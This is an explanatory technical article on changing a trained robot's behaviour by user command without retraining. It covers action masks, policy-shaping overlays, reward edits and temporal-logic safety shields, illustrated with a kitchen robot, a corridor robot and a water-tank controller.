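# Changing a robot's behaviour by user command without retraining it: action shields and rule overlays

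## What does it mean to change a robot's behaviour without retraining it?

Many robots learn their behaviour from data instead of following a program that an engineer wrote. In reinforcement learning, a common method, a robot or a simulated copy of it tries actions, receives a numerical score for the results, and learns over many attempts to favour the actions that score well. Other robots learn by copying recorded demonstrations. Both kinds of training produce a policy, which is a rule that gives each available action a probability in each situation. To change that rule, engineers normally train the robot again, which takes data, computing time and new testing.

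A person working next to the robot may want a change sooner than retraining allows. One line of robotics research therefore leaves the trained policy unchanged and alters how its output turns into action. For example, *Interactive Policy Shaping for Human-Robot Collaboration with Transparent Matrix Overlays* (2023) describes if-then rules that a person can lay over a learned policy by speaking to the robot, and demonstrates them on cooking tasks in simulation and on a physical robot.

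Suppose a kitchen robot prepares breakfast with a person. It has learned to make oatmeal on the stove, but it can also heat food in the microwave, pour cereal, or talk the person through the preparation. One morning the person says, "Don't use the stove." A command like this, about how the robot should behave from now on, is a directive. Unlike a task instruction such as "make breakfast," it restricts how the robot does the job and stays in force until the person withdraws it.

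### States, actions, policies and rewards

OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening chapter of a tutorial on reinforcement learning, defines the standard terms. The state, s, is a complete description of the world at one moment, including where the pan is, whether the stove is on, and how much oatmeal is left. A robot's cameras and sensors usually capture only part of the state, called an observation, but s usually stands for both. An action, a, is something the robot can do next. The kitchen robot has four actions: cook on the stove, use the microwave, pour cereal, or give spoken guidance.

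The policy is then a function π(a | s; θ), the probability of taking action a in state s with weights θ. The weights are the numbers in the neural network that training changes. When there are only a few possible actions, the network typically computes a raw score for each. The softmax function exponentiates each score and divides it by the sum of the exponentials, so that the results are positive and add up to one. The robot then samples its next action from these probabilities or takes the most likely one.

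A reward function, R, supplies the score during training. At each time step t it returns a number, r_t = R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}), which depends on the state, the action, and the state that follows. The robot's designers rarely care about one step in isolation, so they add the rewards up into a return, often with later rewards counting for less:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, with γ between 0 and 1.

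Both the policy and the world involve chance, so the same policy can earn different returns from one run to the next. The expected return, J(π), is the average return over all possible sequences of events, weighted by their probability. Reinforcement learning searches for policy weights that make J(π) large.

A frozen policy, π(a | s; θ), is a trained policy whose weights θ stay fixed while it is in use. The reward function shaped θ during training, but after training the robot chooses each action using only the current state s and the stored weights, so deleting the reward function would not change its behaviour.

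### Where a command can enter

A command such as "Don't use the stove" can change a robot's behaviour at five places, which differ in how much has to happen before the robot acts differently.

| Where the command enters | What it changes | Training needed before behaviour changes? |
|---|---|---|
| Reward function | The score for using the stove | Yes |
| Policy weights | The numbers θ inside the network | Yes, since changing them is what training does |
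| Policy input | The instruction or prompt the network receives | Not at that moment, but only if earlier training taught the network to respond to such wording |
| Action probabilities | The chance of each action, after the network has computed it | No |
| Movement sent to the motors | The chosen action or motion, just before the robot carries it out | No |

An engineer could respond to the directive by setting a penalty of −10 for every use of the stove. That edit alone doesn't change a frozen policy's next action, because the penalty only takes effect when further training updates the weights. Adjusting the weights directly with a few demonstrations of stove-free breakfasts is also training, though perhaps less of it. *PPGuide* (2026), a paper on guiding robot policies, similarly distinguishes methods that update the policy's weights from those that modify its output at run time.

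A robot policy that accepts verbal instructions may not obey a prohibition in them. Vision-language-action (VLA) policies are large pretrained models that turn camera images and a verbal instruction into robot movements, so a person can simply add "don't use the stove" to the instruction. *Localizing and Editing the Goal Representation of a Vision-Language-Action Model* (2026) reports trials in which OpenVLA, an openly available VLA policy, received instructions that forbade a task. It carried out the forbidden task in 27 of 30 trials worded with "not", 12 of 20 with "don't" and 13 of 20 with "never". Across 92 matched cases, adding the negation changed the rate at which the robot performed the task by −5 percentage points (95% confidence interval −14 to +3), so the data are compatible with no effect.

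In that experiment, each negated sentence forbade a whole task, whereas the stove directive restricts how the robot should do a permitted one. The model's final training also used just ten instructions, none containing a negation. Still, the result fits other findings. In *Tell Robot What Not to Do*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested instructions with exclusions, such as a request for any food except the chips, and counted a trial as a success only if the robot finished the task and respected the exclusion. The pretrained policy π0.5 succeeded 2.60% of the time in simulation. After they inserted small extra layers into the network and trained only those, the figure rose to 88.45%. The original weights didn't change, but the improvement still came from training, done in advance for a chosen set of negated instructions.

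Robot policies can also fail to follow instructions that aren't prohibitions. *Unlocking Hidden Skills of Generalist Robot Policies by Steering Them* (Gökmen, Topcu and colleagues, 2026) describes policies that keep reaching for an object familiar from training when a new instruction names a different one, even though they can perform the right grasp. All of these figures are rates measured for particular models and test sets. More training can raise such a rate, but it doesn't guarantee that the robot will follow the instruction. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati, 2026) makes the same point about prompts in general, which can request a behaviour but cannot ensure it.

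A command applied after the input stage no longer depends on how well the network understands language. Software outside the network can change the computed probabilities before the robot draws an action. An action mask sets some of them to zero, while an overlay applies an if-then rule that may lower, raise or move them. Large VLA policies seldom produce a short list of probabilities to edit, so researchers also intervene partway through the computation. Gökmen and colleagues add fixed offsets to the network's internal representation of an action while it forms, and *RoboIRS* (2026) adds offsets derived from earlier successful and failed attempts. Both methods leave the policy's weights unchanged, but someone must work out the offsets from recorded data before the first command arrives.

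The last opportunity to change the behaviour comes after the policy has chosen an action. A component between the policy and the robot, often called a shield, can block the action or substitute another. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two kinds of substitution. Replacement swaps an unsafe action for a safe one that need not resemble it, while projection finds the safe action closest to the proposed one. Projection suits continuous motion, where "closest" has a clear meaning. A slightly slower or wider sweep of the arm is close to the original sweep, but there is no obvious way to measure the distance between choices such as the microwave and a bowl of cereal.

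### The action mask

Of these interventions the action mask is the simplest to state exactly. Write A(s) for the set of actions still allowed in state s. The new policy π′ is

π′(a | s) = π(a | s) / Z(s) if a is in A(s), and 0 otherwise,

where Z(s) is the sum of the old probabilities of all the allowed actions. Dividing by Z(s) makes the new probabilities add up to one again. The new probability of an allowed action is thus proportional to its old one.

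Before the directive, the kitchen robot's policy gives the stove a probability of 0.60. Forbidding the stove leaves 0.25 + 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.40 for the other options, so Z(s) = 0.40.

| Action | Before | Calculation | After "don't use the stove" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cook on the stove | 0.60 | forbidden | 0 |
| Use the microwave | 0.25 | 0.25 / 0.40 | 0.625 |
| Pour cereal | 0.10 | 0.10 / 0.40 | 0.25 |
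| Give spoken guidance | 0.05 | 0.05 / 0.40 | 0.125 |

The microwave was two and a half times as likely as cereal before the command and still is after it. The mask conditions the original policy on the action being allowed. The probabilities are the same as if the robot drew from its original policy and redrew whenever it got "stove".

Other repairs do not preserve the ratios. Krasowski and colleagues describe a form of replacement that lets the policy draw an action first, then swaps a forbidden action for an allowed one picked uniformly at random. In the kitchen, this would move 0.20 of the stove's 0.60 to each of the three allowed actions, giving 0.45 for the microwave, 0.30 for cereal and 0.25 for spoken guidance. The robot would talk the person through breakfast twice as often as under the mask, because of the uniform draw rather than anything it learned.

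Programmers usually apply the mask one step earlier, to the raw scores. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) describes the technique as it developed in game-playing programs, where many moves are illegal at any given moment. The program replaces the score of each illegal move with a very large negative number, such as −100,000,000, which the softmax turns into a probability of almost zero. In the paper's example, masking one of four equally likely actions raises the probability of each remaining action from 0.25 to 0.33.

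Their experiments also show that the restriction is in the mask, not in what the agents learned. They trained agents to harvest resources in a simple strategy game with a mask on, then tested the same agents with the mask off. On the largest map, the average score dropped from 40 to about 17, as the agents spent much of each game trying to command units that were not valid choices. The kitchen case is simpler because the policy learned without a mask and never changes. When the person says "you can use the stove again", deleting one entry from the list restores exactly the original probabilities of 0.60, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05.

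Masking only redistributes probability among actions the policy already considers, so an action that started at zero stays at zero. If the robot had never learned to use a toaster, forbidding the stove would not make it use one. (Gökmen and colleagues derive the corresponding result for their internal offsets, that a motion to which the policy assigns no probability still has none after steering.) Masking can also make the robot choose an option the policy hardly ever chose. If the person went on to forbid the microwave and the cereal, the probability of spoken guidance would jump from 0.05 to 1, however poor a choice it was. If the person forbade that as well, Z(s) would be zero and the formula would be undefined, so the designers must decide beforehand what the robot does in that case, for instance stop and ask.

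While the mask is in force, it formally guarantees that the robot will not select the action labelled "cook on the stove", however strongly the network favours it. The success rates of the language-following policies offer no such guarantee. The mask's guarantee does not cover a mislabelled action, and it would not stop the robot from giving the person spoken instructions for a stovetop recipe. Krasowski and colleagues count an action as allowed only if a model of the robot and its surroundings shows that every state the action could lead to is safe and leaves at least one safe action to take next. A list of forbidden actions does not check what those later states would be.

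### A user's directive and a designer's constraint

The formula treats all prohibitions alike, but people who build and use robots have to distinguish a user's commands from a designer's safety rules. A user may say "don't use the stove" during a task, perhaps only as a preference, and take it back ten minutes later. The designer sets a rule such as "never leave a lit burner unattended" before the robot enters anyone's kitchen, based on an assessment of what could go wrong. The user should not be able to remove that rule by talking to the robot.

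The European Union's Machinery Regulation makes a similar division. Under its rules on control systems, the manufacturer sets the limits of the safety functions as part of a risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may then change settings or rules in ways that could lead to a hazardous situation, even while the machine is learning. Once someone has given the order to stop, nothing may prevent the machine from stopping.

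A designer can build the division into the mask by keeping two lists. Let D(s) be the actions that the designer's constraints permit in state s, and U(s) the actions that the user's current directives permit. The robot chooses only from actions in both:

A(s) = D(s) ∩ U(s).

A new directive can shrink U(s), and withdrawing it can restore what it removed, but no change to U(s) lets the robot take an action that D(s) excludes. For example, the designer may have ruled out cooking on the stove while a dish towel is on the burner. If the person lifts the ban on the stove while the towel is there, the probability of cooking on it stays at zero until someone moves the towel.

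The source of a constraint does not determine how serious it is. A user might forbid the stove because a burner is leaking gas, which is a safety reason the designer could not have foreseen. The robot hears only the command, so it cannot tell this from a ban made because the kitchen is too hot. Both directives go on the user's list, and anyone authorised to speak for the user can remove either.

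## Why edit the policy and not the reward function?

A new penalty in the reward function does not change a trained robot's behaviour until the robot or its engineers use it to recompute something, such as a network's weights, a table of estimated values, or a plan. An edit to the policy's output skips that computation and takes effect at the next decision. This can save anything from a single control step to hours, depending on the computation.

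### A worked example

Take a much simplified kitchen robot that keeps learning while it works (the numbers are only an illustration). It stores one value for each appliance, an estimate of the reward for using it, and always picks the appliance with the highest value. The stove stands at 10 and the microwave at 8. After each use, the robot moves the stored value a tenth of the way towards the reward it received:

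new value = old value + 0.1 × (reward − old value).

The factor 0.1 is the learning rate. When the person says "Don't use the stove", an engineer subtracts 5 from the reward for using it, so each use now earns 5. But the stored value is still 10, so the robot goes back to the stove. After n more uses, the stored value is 5 + 5 × 0.9ⁿ.

| Uses since the edit | Stored value of the stove | Value of the microwave | Next choice |
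|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.00 | 8 | stove |
| 1 | 9.50 | 8 | stove |
| 2 | 9.05 | 8 | stove |
| 3 | 8.65 | 8 | stove |
| 4 | 8.28 | 8 | stove |
| 5 | 7.95 | 8 | microwave |

The robot uses the stove five more times before it switches. An action mask would have prevented the first of the five.

A bigger penalty shortens the delay but can't remove it. Any penalty above 20 lowers the stove's value below 8 after a single use, but this robot learns about the new reward only by receiving it, so it has to use the stove at least once. A penalty below 2 never works, because the stove's value then settles above 8.

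Withdrawing the command is harder still with a changed reward, whereas a mask takes one deletion. Suppose the engineer had chosen a penalty of 1,000, which drives the stove's stored value to −90 after one use. When the person lifts the ban and the engineer restores the old reward, the stored value stays low, so the robot keeps avoiding the stove and the value isn't corrected. Even if someone made the robot practise, it would need 38 uses before the value rose above 8 again.

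The engineer could also overwrite the stored value of the stove. In this example that works immediately, but it amounts to editing the policy, because the stored values alone determine the robot's choice. Overwriting is harder when a task has many steps. The value of filling a pan with water depends on what the robot will do with the pan later, so a penalty at the stove must also change the estimates for all the earlier steps. A frozen policy network may have no separate value for the stove to overwrite.

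### What retraining costs

*Leveraging Human-In-The-Loop Demonstrations in Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Van and colleagues, 2026) measured the effort of retraining a robot arm already in service. The arm reaches for a cube while avoiding a box. Each motion is first tested in a digital twin, a simulation kept up to date with camera images of the real workspace. When the researchers swapped the box for a larger one, the arm hit it in the simulation under the trained policy, and training resumed there.

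The original training took 1.029 million steps. Retraining added 150,000, and each timed run took 1.85 to 2.07 hours with four runs sharing one graphics card. All six policies retrained without human help succeeded in every test episode. But in three other altered scenes, the same procedure averaged 67% success when the researchers moved the goal, 17% with a tall box in the way, and zero with an added pillar.

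An operator can help by demonstrating the motion in virtual reality, but one operator needed 35 minutes and 230 attempts to produce ten acceptable demonstrations. The best way to use such demonstrations also varied from scene to scene.

These figures show how much retraining requires, but they don't compare it with editing the policy. The larger box required motions that the old policy did not produce, and a mask could not have added them. The stove directive requires less because the robot already knows how to use the microwave.

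A second difficulty is collecting the feedback. *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues, 2026) covers 20 studies in which robots were trained with feedback from the people they worked with. The studies collected ratings, preferences, corrections and demonstrations, using anything from buttons to brain signals. In every case, developers had to convert the feedback into a reward score before the learning algorithm could use it. Human feedback alone did not produce a good policy, so developers often pre-trained the robot in simulation, in some cases also with synthetic feedback.

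The review includes an experiment in which busy people gave little feedback. In virtual reality, 44 people sorted crates beside a robot for up to 15 minutes and rated whether it kept enough distance from others. Participants prompted by the system gave 9.2 ratings on average, while those who chose when to rate gave 5.2. The unprompted ratings were still more useful because they matched much more closely how safe people later said they had felt. Of the prompted ratings, 93% were positive, including ratings from people who had not felt safe.

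A directive is like unprompted feedback in that the person speaks up when something bothers them. It also specifies the action to avoid, whereas with a thumbs-down the algorithm must infer which part of the robot's behaviour was at fault. Five thumbs-downs in fifteen minutes give it little data to learn from.

### Reading feedback as a label on the action

*Policy Shaping* (Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, 2013) proposed a way to use feedback without converting it into reward. A person watches a learner that is still in training and sometimes comments "right" or "wrong" after an action. Earlier methods turned these comments into numbers, say +1 and −1, and added them to the reward. Policy shaping treats each comment as evidence about whether the action was the best one available in that state.

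*Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, a 2015 follow-up by Cederborg, Grover and colleagues, explains why the distinction matters. If comments count as reward, the learner will try to maximise their sum. The teacher must therefore criticise an action that creates a problem heavily enough to outweigh all the praise the learner later receives for limiting the damage. Otherwise, the learner would gain by causing trouble and cleaning it up. Few people give feedback that way. They tend to give more praise than criticism, and they stop praising once the learner seems to have understood. Judging a single action is much easier for them.

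The algorithm of Griffith and colleagues, called Advise, needs one number to describe the teacher. This is the consistency C, the probability that a comment agrees with what is really best. For each state s and action a, the program counts the "right" comments, subtracts the "wrong" ones, and calls the difference Δ(s,a). Taken on its own, the probability that the action is a good one is

C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ).

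With no comments, Δ is zero and the formula gives one half. If C is 0.8, one "right" raises the probability to 0.8 and one "wrong" lowers it to 0.2. If C is 0.5, the teacher is guessing, and the probability stays at one half however many comments there are.

Advise further assumes that only one action is best in each state, so a comment on one action also bears on the others. The feedback policy π_F then gives each action a weight of

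C^Δ(s,a) × (1 − C)^(sum of Δ(s,j) over all other actions j).

The learner has a policy of its own, π_R, built from the rewards it has received. Griffith and colleagues used Bayesian Q-learning, which stores a range of plausible values for each action and estimates from them how likely each action is to be the best. Advise multiplies the two policies and rescales:

π(a | s) ∝ π_R(a | s) × π_F(a | s).

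Multiplication is the correct way to combine two sources of evidence that are independent given the truth. It also gives more weight to whichever source is more certain.

Advise was made for learning agents, but the last formula does not require π_R to change, so it can be tried on the frozen kitchen policy. With C = 0.8, each "wrong" divides the stove's weight relative to the other actions by C / (1 − C) = 4.

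| "Wrong" comments on the stove | Stove | Microwave | Cereal | Spoken guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.09 | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.61 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| Action mask | 0 | 0.625 | 0.25 | 0.125 |

One comment changes the next decision, and more comments bring the probabilities closer to those under the mask. The mask is the limiting case in which C equals 1 and a single "wrong" reduces the action's probability to zero. When C is below 1, the stove always keeps some probability, so Advise can make a forbidden action rare but cannot rule it out.

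Counting comments turns feedback into a number, as a reward does. But the count measures how strong the evidence is about one choice, and the learner does not add it up over time or try to collect more of it.

A comment in Advise applies only to the state in which the person made it, whereas "don't use the stove" applies everywhere. In *Policy Shaping in Continuous State Spaces*, Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz use a neural network to generalise the comments to similar states. On average, it matched or outperformed the comparison methods in simulation. But the network must first learn from the comments, which brings back some of the delay. A directive avoids this delay because its wording specifies where it applies.

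### How well policy shaping works

Griffith and colleagues tested Advise on small versions of two video games. Pac-Man had a 5 × 5 grid with two food pellets and one ghost, and Frogger had a 4 × 4 grid with two cars and two water hazards. A program acted as the teacher, using a list of best actions that a person had written, so that the researchers could control how often it commented and how often it was right. They measured the total reward over 300 games against that of an unaided learner, as a share of the maximum possible. A negative score means the learner did worse with the feedback than without it.

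"Policy Shaping: Integrating Human Feedback with Reinforcement Learning" compares Advise with reward shaping, which adds the feedback to the reward, and with two methods that turn feedback into a value used only to choose actions. Action biasing adds that value to the learner's own estimate, and control sharing sometimes chooses the action from the feedback alone.

| Method | Pac-Man, perfect teacher | Frogger, perfect teacher | Pac-Man, moderate teacher | Frogger, moderate teacher |
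|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advise | 0.77 | 0.45 | 0.13 | 0.22 |
| Action biasing | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Control sharing | 0.34 | 0.07 | −0.18 | 0.01 |
| Reward shaping | 0.54 | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.05 |

The perfect teacher commented on every action and was always right, while the moderate one commented half the time and was right 80% of the time. Advise was clearly the best method with the perfect teacher. With the moderate one, it came first in Frogger but third in Pac-Man. Advise was also the steadiest method. There were two harsher tests, one where the teacher commented on only a tenth of the actions and one where the teacher was right only 55% of the time. Control sharing fell as low as −2.87 in these tests, but Advise never fell below −0.01.

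The other three methods have settings for how strongly feedback counts and how fast its influence fades, and the right values depend on the size of the game. On a larger Frogger board with 33,360 states, all three had almost no effect with the old settings, while Advise still beat the unaided learner. Advise does need an estimate of C, the probability that the teacher's feedback is right. Setting C to 0.55 for a teacher who was right 80% of the time removed most of the benefit.

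Cederborg and colleagues then replaced the simulated teacher with 26 people, who commented on recorded Pac-Man games. A learner that used their comments scored an average of 462 points on one board and 413 on another. It scored 444 and 372 with comments from a simulated teacher, and 426 and 354 without a teacher. People may have helped more because they accepted several good ways to play, while the simulated teacher marked every departure from its one winning strategy as wrong. About 30% of the time, people made no comment. When the experimenters told them that silence would count as approval, the scores fell to 447 and 371, so a robot that treats a user's silence as approval may lose information.

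All of these learners played simple games and were free to explore. The experiments are good evidence that people can judge actions usefully, but we can infer little from them about physical robots.

### Where in the learner should feedback go?

Knox and Stone approached the same question differently. A person first trains a program by pressing buttons for approval and disapproval. This produces a model, Ĥ(s,a), that predicts how much the person would approve of each action. A second learner, which also receives the task's ordinary reward, can then use Ĥ in several ways. In the formulas below, Q(s,a) is the learner's estimate of the long-run reward for an action, and β sets how much weight Ĥ gets.

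| Method | How it uses Ĥ |
|---|---|
| Reward shaping | Learns from R + βĤ in place of R |
| Q augmentation | Uses Q + βĤ both to choose actions and to update its estimates |
| Action biasing | Uses Q + βĤ only to choose actions |
| Control sharing | With probability β takes the action Ĥ rates highest, otherwise chooses as usual |

Knox and Stone (2010), in *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*, tested these four methods and four others on Mountain Car, in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. Action biasing earned the most reward over the whole run, followed by control sharing. Reward shaping also helped, and it was the only method that consistently improved final performance when the learner began with optimistic estimates.

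In *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward*, Knox and Stone (2012) added a second task, balancing a pole on a moving cart, and tried many values of β. The two methods that affect only the choice of action again did best, followed by Q augmentation. On the pole task, reward shaping made no significant difference even at its best setting. Across both tasks, feedback helped more when it influenced the choice of action more directly and interfered less with the learning of values. Reward shaping influences behaviour only indirectly, by changing what the learner is trying to estimate.

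This supports acting on the policy, with two reservations. The human models came from very few people, two for Mountain Car and one, an author, for the pole. More importantly, Knox and Stone wanted the learner to master the original task sooner, so in most methods they let the human influence fade, and they scored the result by the original reward. A user who bans the stove wants a lasting change that the original reward would rate as worse. The experiments show where feedback works fastest, but they did not test whether a robot keeps obeying.

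### Reward changes that leave the best policy unchanged

Ng, Harada and Russell proved a result in 1999 that shows what a reward edit has to do to enforce a directive. They asked which extra rewards can speed up learning without changing which policy is best. Their answer starts from a potential, Φ(s), a number attached to each state. The extra reward for moving from state s to state s′ is

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

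where γ is the discount factor. Over a whole task the terms cancel in pairs, because the potential of each state enters once with a plus sign when the robot arrives and once with a minus sign when it leaves. If the final state has a potential of zero, only −Φ(starting state) remains. Every course of action from the same start gains or loses the same amount, so the best one stays the best. As Knox and Stone put it in their 2010 paper, a fixed extra reward must have this form to guarantee that the set of best policies stays the same.

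In the kitchen, an engineer might set a potential of −5 for every state in which the stove is on and zero for all others. Leaving discounting aside, the robot loses 5 when it turns the stove on and gets 5 back when it turns the stove off. It might learn a little differently at first, but after training it would cook on the stove as before.

A reward edit that enforces a directive therefore has to change the best policy, and such edits can have side effects. For example, Griffith and colleagues found that their reward-shaping learner could get stuck in endless loops when feedback was rare or unreliable. In Frogger this happened whenever the reward for "right" feedback was greater than 1, and in Pac-Man the character moved back and forth between two neighbouring squares until the ghost came near. The potential-based method that Knox and Stone tried in 2010 had the opposite weakness, with the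 least influence of the eight methods they tried.

### When a reward edit is fast

Some robots plan afresh from the reward at each step instead of storing the results of past training. For them, the delay in the stove example almost disappears.

Yu, Gileadi and colleagues (2023), in *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis*, built such a system. A language model (GPT-4) first expands the user's request into a description of the motion, and then writes code that sets the reward. The reward is a sum of terms, each with a weight w and a target ψ. To make a four-legged robot raise its body, for example, one term penalises the distance between the body's current height h and the desired height ψ:

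R_h = −w · |h − ψ|.

A planner called MuJoCo MPC then chooses the robot's actions using model predictive control (MPC). At every control step, it simulates possible action sequences over a short horizon, picks the best one it finds, carries out the first action, and plans again. If the user asks for a change and the language model rewrites the weights, the planner uses the new weights the next time it plans, so no network needs retraining.

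The system reliably solved 90% of 17 tasks with a simulated four-legged robot and a simulated arm and hand, while a version that could only combine ready-made skills solved 50%. The researchers also ran it on a real arm. These rates are for carrying out requests and do not show how often the robot respects a prohibition. A prohibition would be one more term in the reward function's sum, and other terms can outweigh it. The approach also needs a simulation that predicts the robot's surroundings well. An instruction to avoid the stove would affect the plan only once using the stove came within the planning horizon.

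Stored values can also respond quickly if training has broken them down in the right way. Successor features do this by recording how much of each relevant quantity the robot can expect after an action. Suppose that using the stove brings a breakfast of quality 10 and one use of the stove, and that the microwave brings a quality of 8 and no use of the stove. If a stove use costs nothing, the values are 10 and 8. If the engineer changes the cost to 5, they become

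stove: 10 − 5 × 1 = 5  microwave: 8 − 5 × 0 = 8,

and the robot switches at its next decision, without the five extra uses. This works only if the designers chose "use of the stove" as one of the quantities before training. The recorded quantities also assume that the robot goes on behaving as it used to after this action, so the new choice may not be the best one possible under the new reward.

Residual Q-Learning brings the two approaches close together. It adds a new reward to a trained policy without needing to know the reward behind it, on the assumption that the policy's probabilities reflect how good each action is. For a task with a single step, the new policy is

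π′(a | s) ∝ π(a | s) × exp(extra reward / α),

where α is a constant that sets how much randomness the policy keeps. With α at 1 and a penalty of 5, the stove's probability drops from 0.60 to 0.01. In this case the reward edit is an edit of the policy, and an infinite penalty gives exactly the action mask. In longer tasks, a single number per action is not enough. The formula then needs the total extra reward to expect from this action onwards, and the robot has to learn or plan that.

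### What a reward expresses better

A reward function can represent a trade-off. Suppose the microwave is broken and cereal is worth only 3. Cooking on the stove is still worth 5 after a penalty of 5, so the robot uses it. That is sensible if the person prefers the stove off on hot days, but dangerous if they smelled gas. A mask stops the robot from using the stove in both cases. An overlay can instead lower the probability of using the stove without making it zero, but someone has to choose how much to lower it.

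Rewards can also cover situations that no one listed. If the robot can recognise a flame, a penalty for open flames also applies to a camping burner on the counter, whereas a mask on the action "cook on the stove" does not. Rewards also suit the way people often describe what they want. Yu and colleagues designed their system around the observation that instructions tend to name outcomes ("stand up") rather than the forces at each joint.

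The last advantage of retraining is that the robot can plan ahead. A robot that has relearned its values would head for the microwave from the start. A mask blocks individual actions but leaves the frozen policy unchanged, so the robot may still fill a pan and carry it to the stove, as it learned to do in training, before the mask blocks the next step.

### When the policy edit is faster

Whether a policy edit is faster than a reward edit depends first on how the robot chooses its actions. If it acts from stored weights, or from values that combine all parts of the reward into one number, a reward edit has no effect until the robot is retrained. If it replans at every step or stores a separate value for each part of the reward, a reward edit can take effect just as quickly as a policy edit. Turning the person's words into something a program can use adds the same delay to both.

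The policy must also have an acceptable alternative already, because a mask cannot create one. The software must be able to identify which actions the command refers to.

The choice also depends on how long the command will stay in force. If a person bans the stove for ten minutes while cleaning it, two hours of retraining would finish long after the ban had ended, and the robot would then need retraining again to undo the change. If a household never wants the stove used again, two hours of retraining is worthwhile because the robot learns to plan its whole morning around the microwave. Engineers can also use both methods, masking the stove immediately and retraining the robot overnight.

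## How does an action shield decide what to block?

An action mask needs a list of forbidden actions. A command like "don't use the stove" names the action to forbid, but for a rule like "never let the pot boil over", a shield has to work out which actions to forbid in each situation. Turning up the heat is fine under a half-empty pot of milk but a mistake under a full one, and once the milk reaches the rim it may be too late to act.

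In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues took shields from earlier work on software that reacts to its surroundings and adapted them to learned policies. In their paper and the later ones discussed here, a designer sets the constraint before the robot starts. None of these papers tested commands that a user gives during a task.

### Why one step of lookahead is not enough

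Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a car heading for a cliff. The car has to brake long before the edge, when nothing has gone wrong yet.

A smaller example shows how a shield determines when to block an action. A delivery robot rolls along a corridor towards a flight of stairs. Its speed can be 0, 1, 2 or 3 cells per step. At each step it can raise or lower its speed by one or keep it the same, and then it moves the number of cells equal to its new speed. The rule is never to go over the edge, and the frozen policy always picks the highest speed it can.

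A one-step rule blocks an action only if it would take the robot over the edge on the next move. A shield with lookahead also blocks actions after which the robot could no longer stop in time. In both cases below, the robot starts at speed 3 with 10 free cells ahead.

| Step | With the one-step rule | With the shield |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | speed 3, 7 cells left | speed 3, 7 cells left |
| 2 | speed 3, 4 cells left | speed 3, 4 cells left |
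| 3 | speed 3, 1 cell left | speed 2, 2 cells left |
| 4 | speed 2 at the slowest, over the edge | speed 1, 1 cell left |
| 5 | | speed 1, 0 cells left |
| 6 | | stopped at the edge |

The one-step rule permits speed 3 in step 3 because the robot still ends up on the floor. In the next step, the robot can slow down only to speed 2, but it has just one cell of floor left, so every available action breaks the rule.

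The shield avoids this by searching backwards from the edge:

1. Mark every state in which all choices take the robot over the edge on the next move. These are speed 3 with 0 or 1 free cells, and speed 2 with none.
2. Mark every state in which all choices lead over the edge or into a marked state. This adds speed 3 with 2 free cells, because slowing to 2 would leave the robot at speed 2 with none.
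3. Repeat until a pass adds nothing new. Here the third pass adds nothing.

The unmarked states are safe. To be in one, the robot needs at least three free cells at speed 3 and at least one at speed 2. The shield permits only actions that lead to an unmarked state, so it made the robot brake in step 3.

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a 2024 survey by Koenighofer, Bloem and colleagues, applies the same search to a delivery drone in wind. The search marks a cell as dangerous if, whatever the drone does, the wind could push it into a building or another dangerous cell. The search time grows in proportion to the number of states and transitions in the model.

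### From a written rule to a shield

Alshiekh and colleagues automate this for a broad class of rules. Their running example is a 100-litre hot water tank with a controller that opens and closes the inlet valve. Each second, 0 to 1 litre flows out, and 1 to 2 litres flow in if the valve is open. The tank must never overflow or run dry. To limit wear, the valve must also stay open or closed for at least three seconds after each change.

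The designer first writes the rule in temporal logic, which adds a few operators to ordinary logic: G for "always", X for "at the next step", F for "eventually" and U for "until". "Never run dry" becomes G(level > 0). The rule for closing the valve is

G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close)).

In words, whenever the valve is open and then closes at the next step, it stays closed for the two steps after that. In the same notation, "don't use the stove" is G ¬stove, where ¬ means "not". The method covers safety rules, those whose violations always show up after a finite number of steps. "Eventually serve breakfast" is not a safety rule, because however long the robot delays, it could still serve breakfast later.

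A program then translates the formula into an automaton, a set of states connected by arrows, which tracks the part of the past that the rule depends on. For the valve, the automaton tracks how recently the setting changed. One extra state means the rule has been broken.

The designer also supplies a coarse model of the environment, which lists what can happen but needs no probabilities. For example, when the valve is open, the level can rise by 0 to 2 litres in a second. The model leaves out everything irrelevant to the rule, such as how much energy the heater uses.

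The program combines the automaton and the model into a two-player game. On each turn, the environment picks any observation the model permits, such as a new water level, and then the robot picks an action. The robot loses if the game ever reaches "rule broken". The game for the tank has 602 states.

Finally, the program solves the game by a backward search like the one for the stairs. This finds the winning region, the set of states from which the robot can follow the rule forever, whatever the environment does. The shield allows every action that is certain to keep the game inside this region and blocks the rest.

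For the tank, this means the controller may not open the valve when the level is above 93 litres. Once open, the valve has to stay open for three seconds, and up to 6 litres could flow in while nothing flows out. Opening it at 94 could therefore bring the level to 100. When the tank runs low, the shield keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres, since 3 litres could drain away before the valve may open again. The numbers 93 and 4 follow from the rule and the model, so the designer never specified them.

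### Before the policy or after it

Alshiekh and colleagues describe two places for the shield. A preemptive shield acts before the policy chooses and supplies a list of safe actions. For a frozen policy, this list can serve as the designer's set D(s), and an action mask then blocks every action that is not on it. A post-posed shield acts after the policy chooses, passing safe actions on to the robot and replacing unsafe ones. This also works with a frozen policy, which needs no information about the shield.

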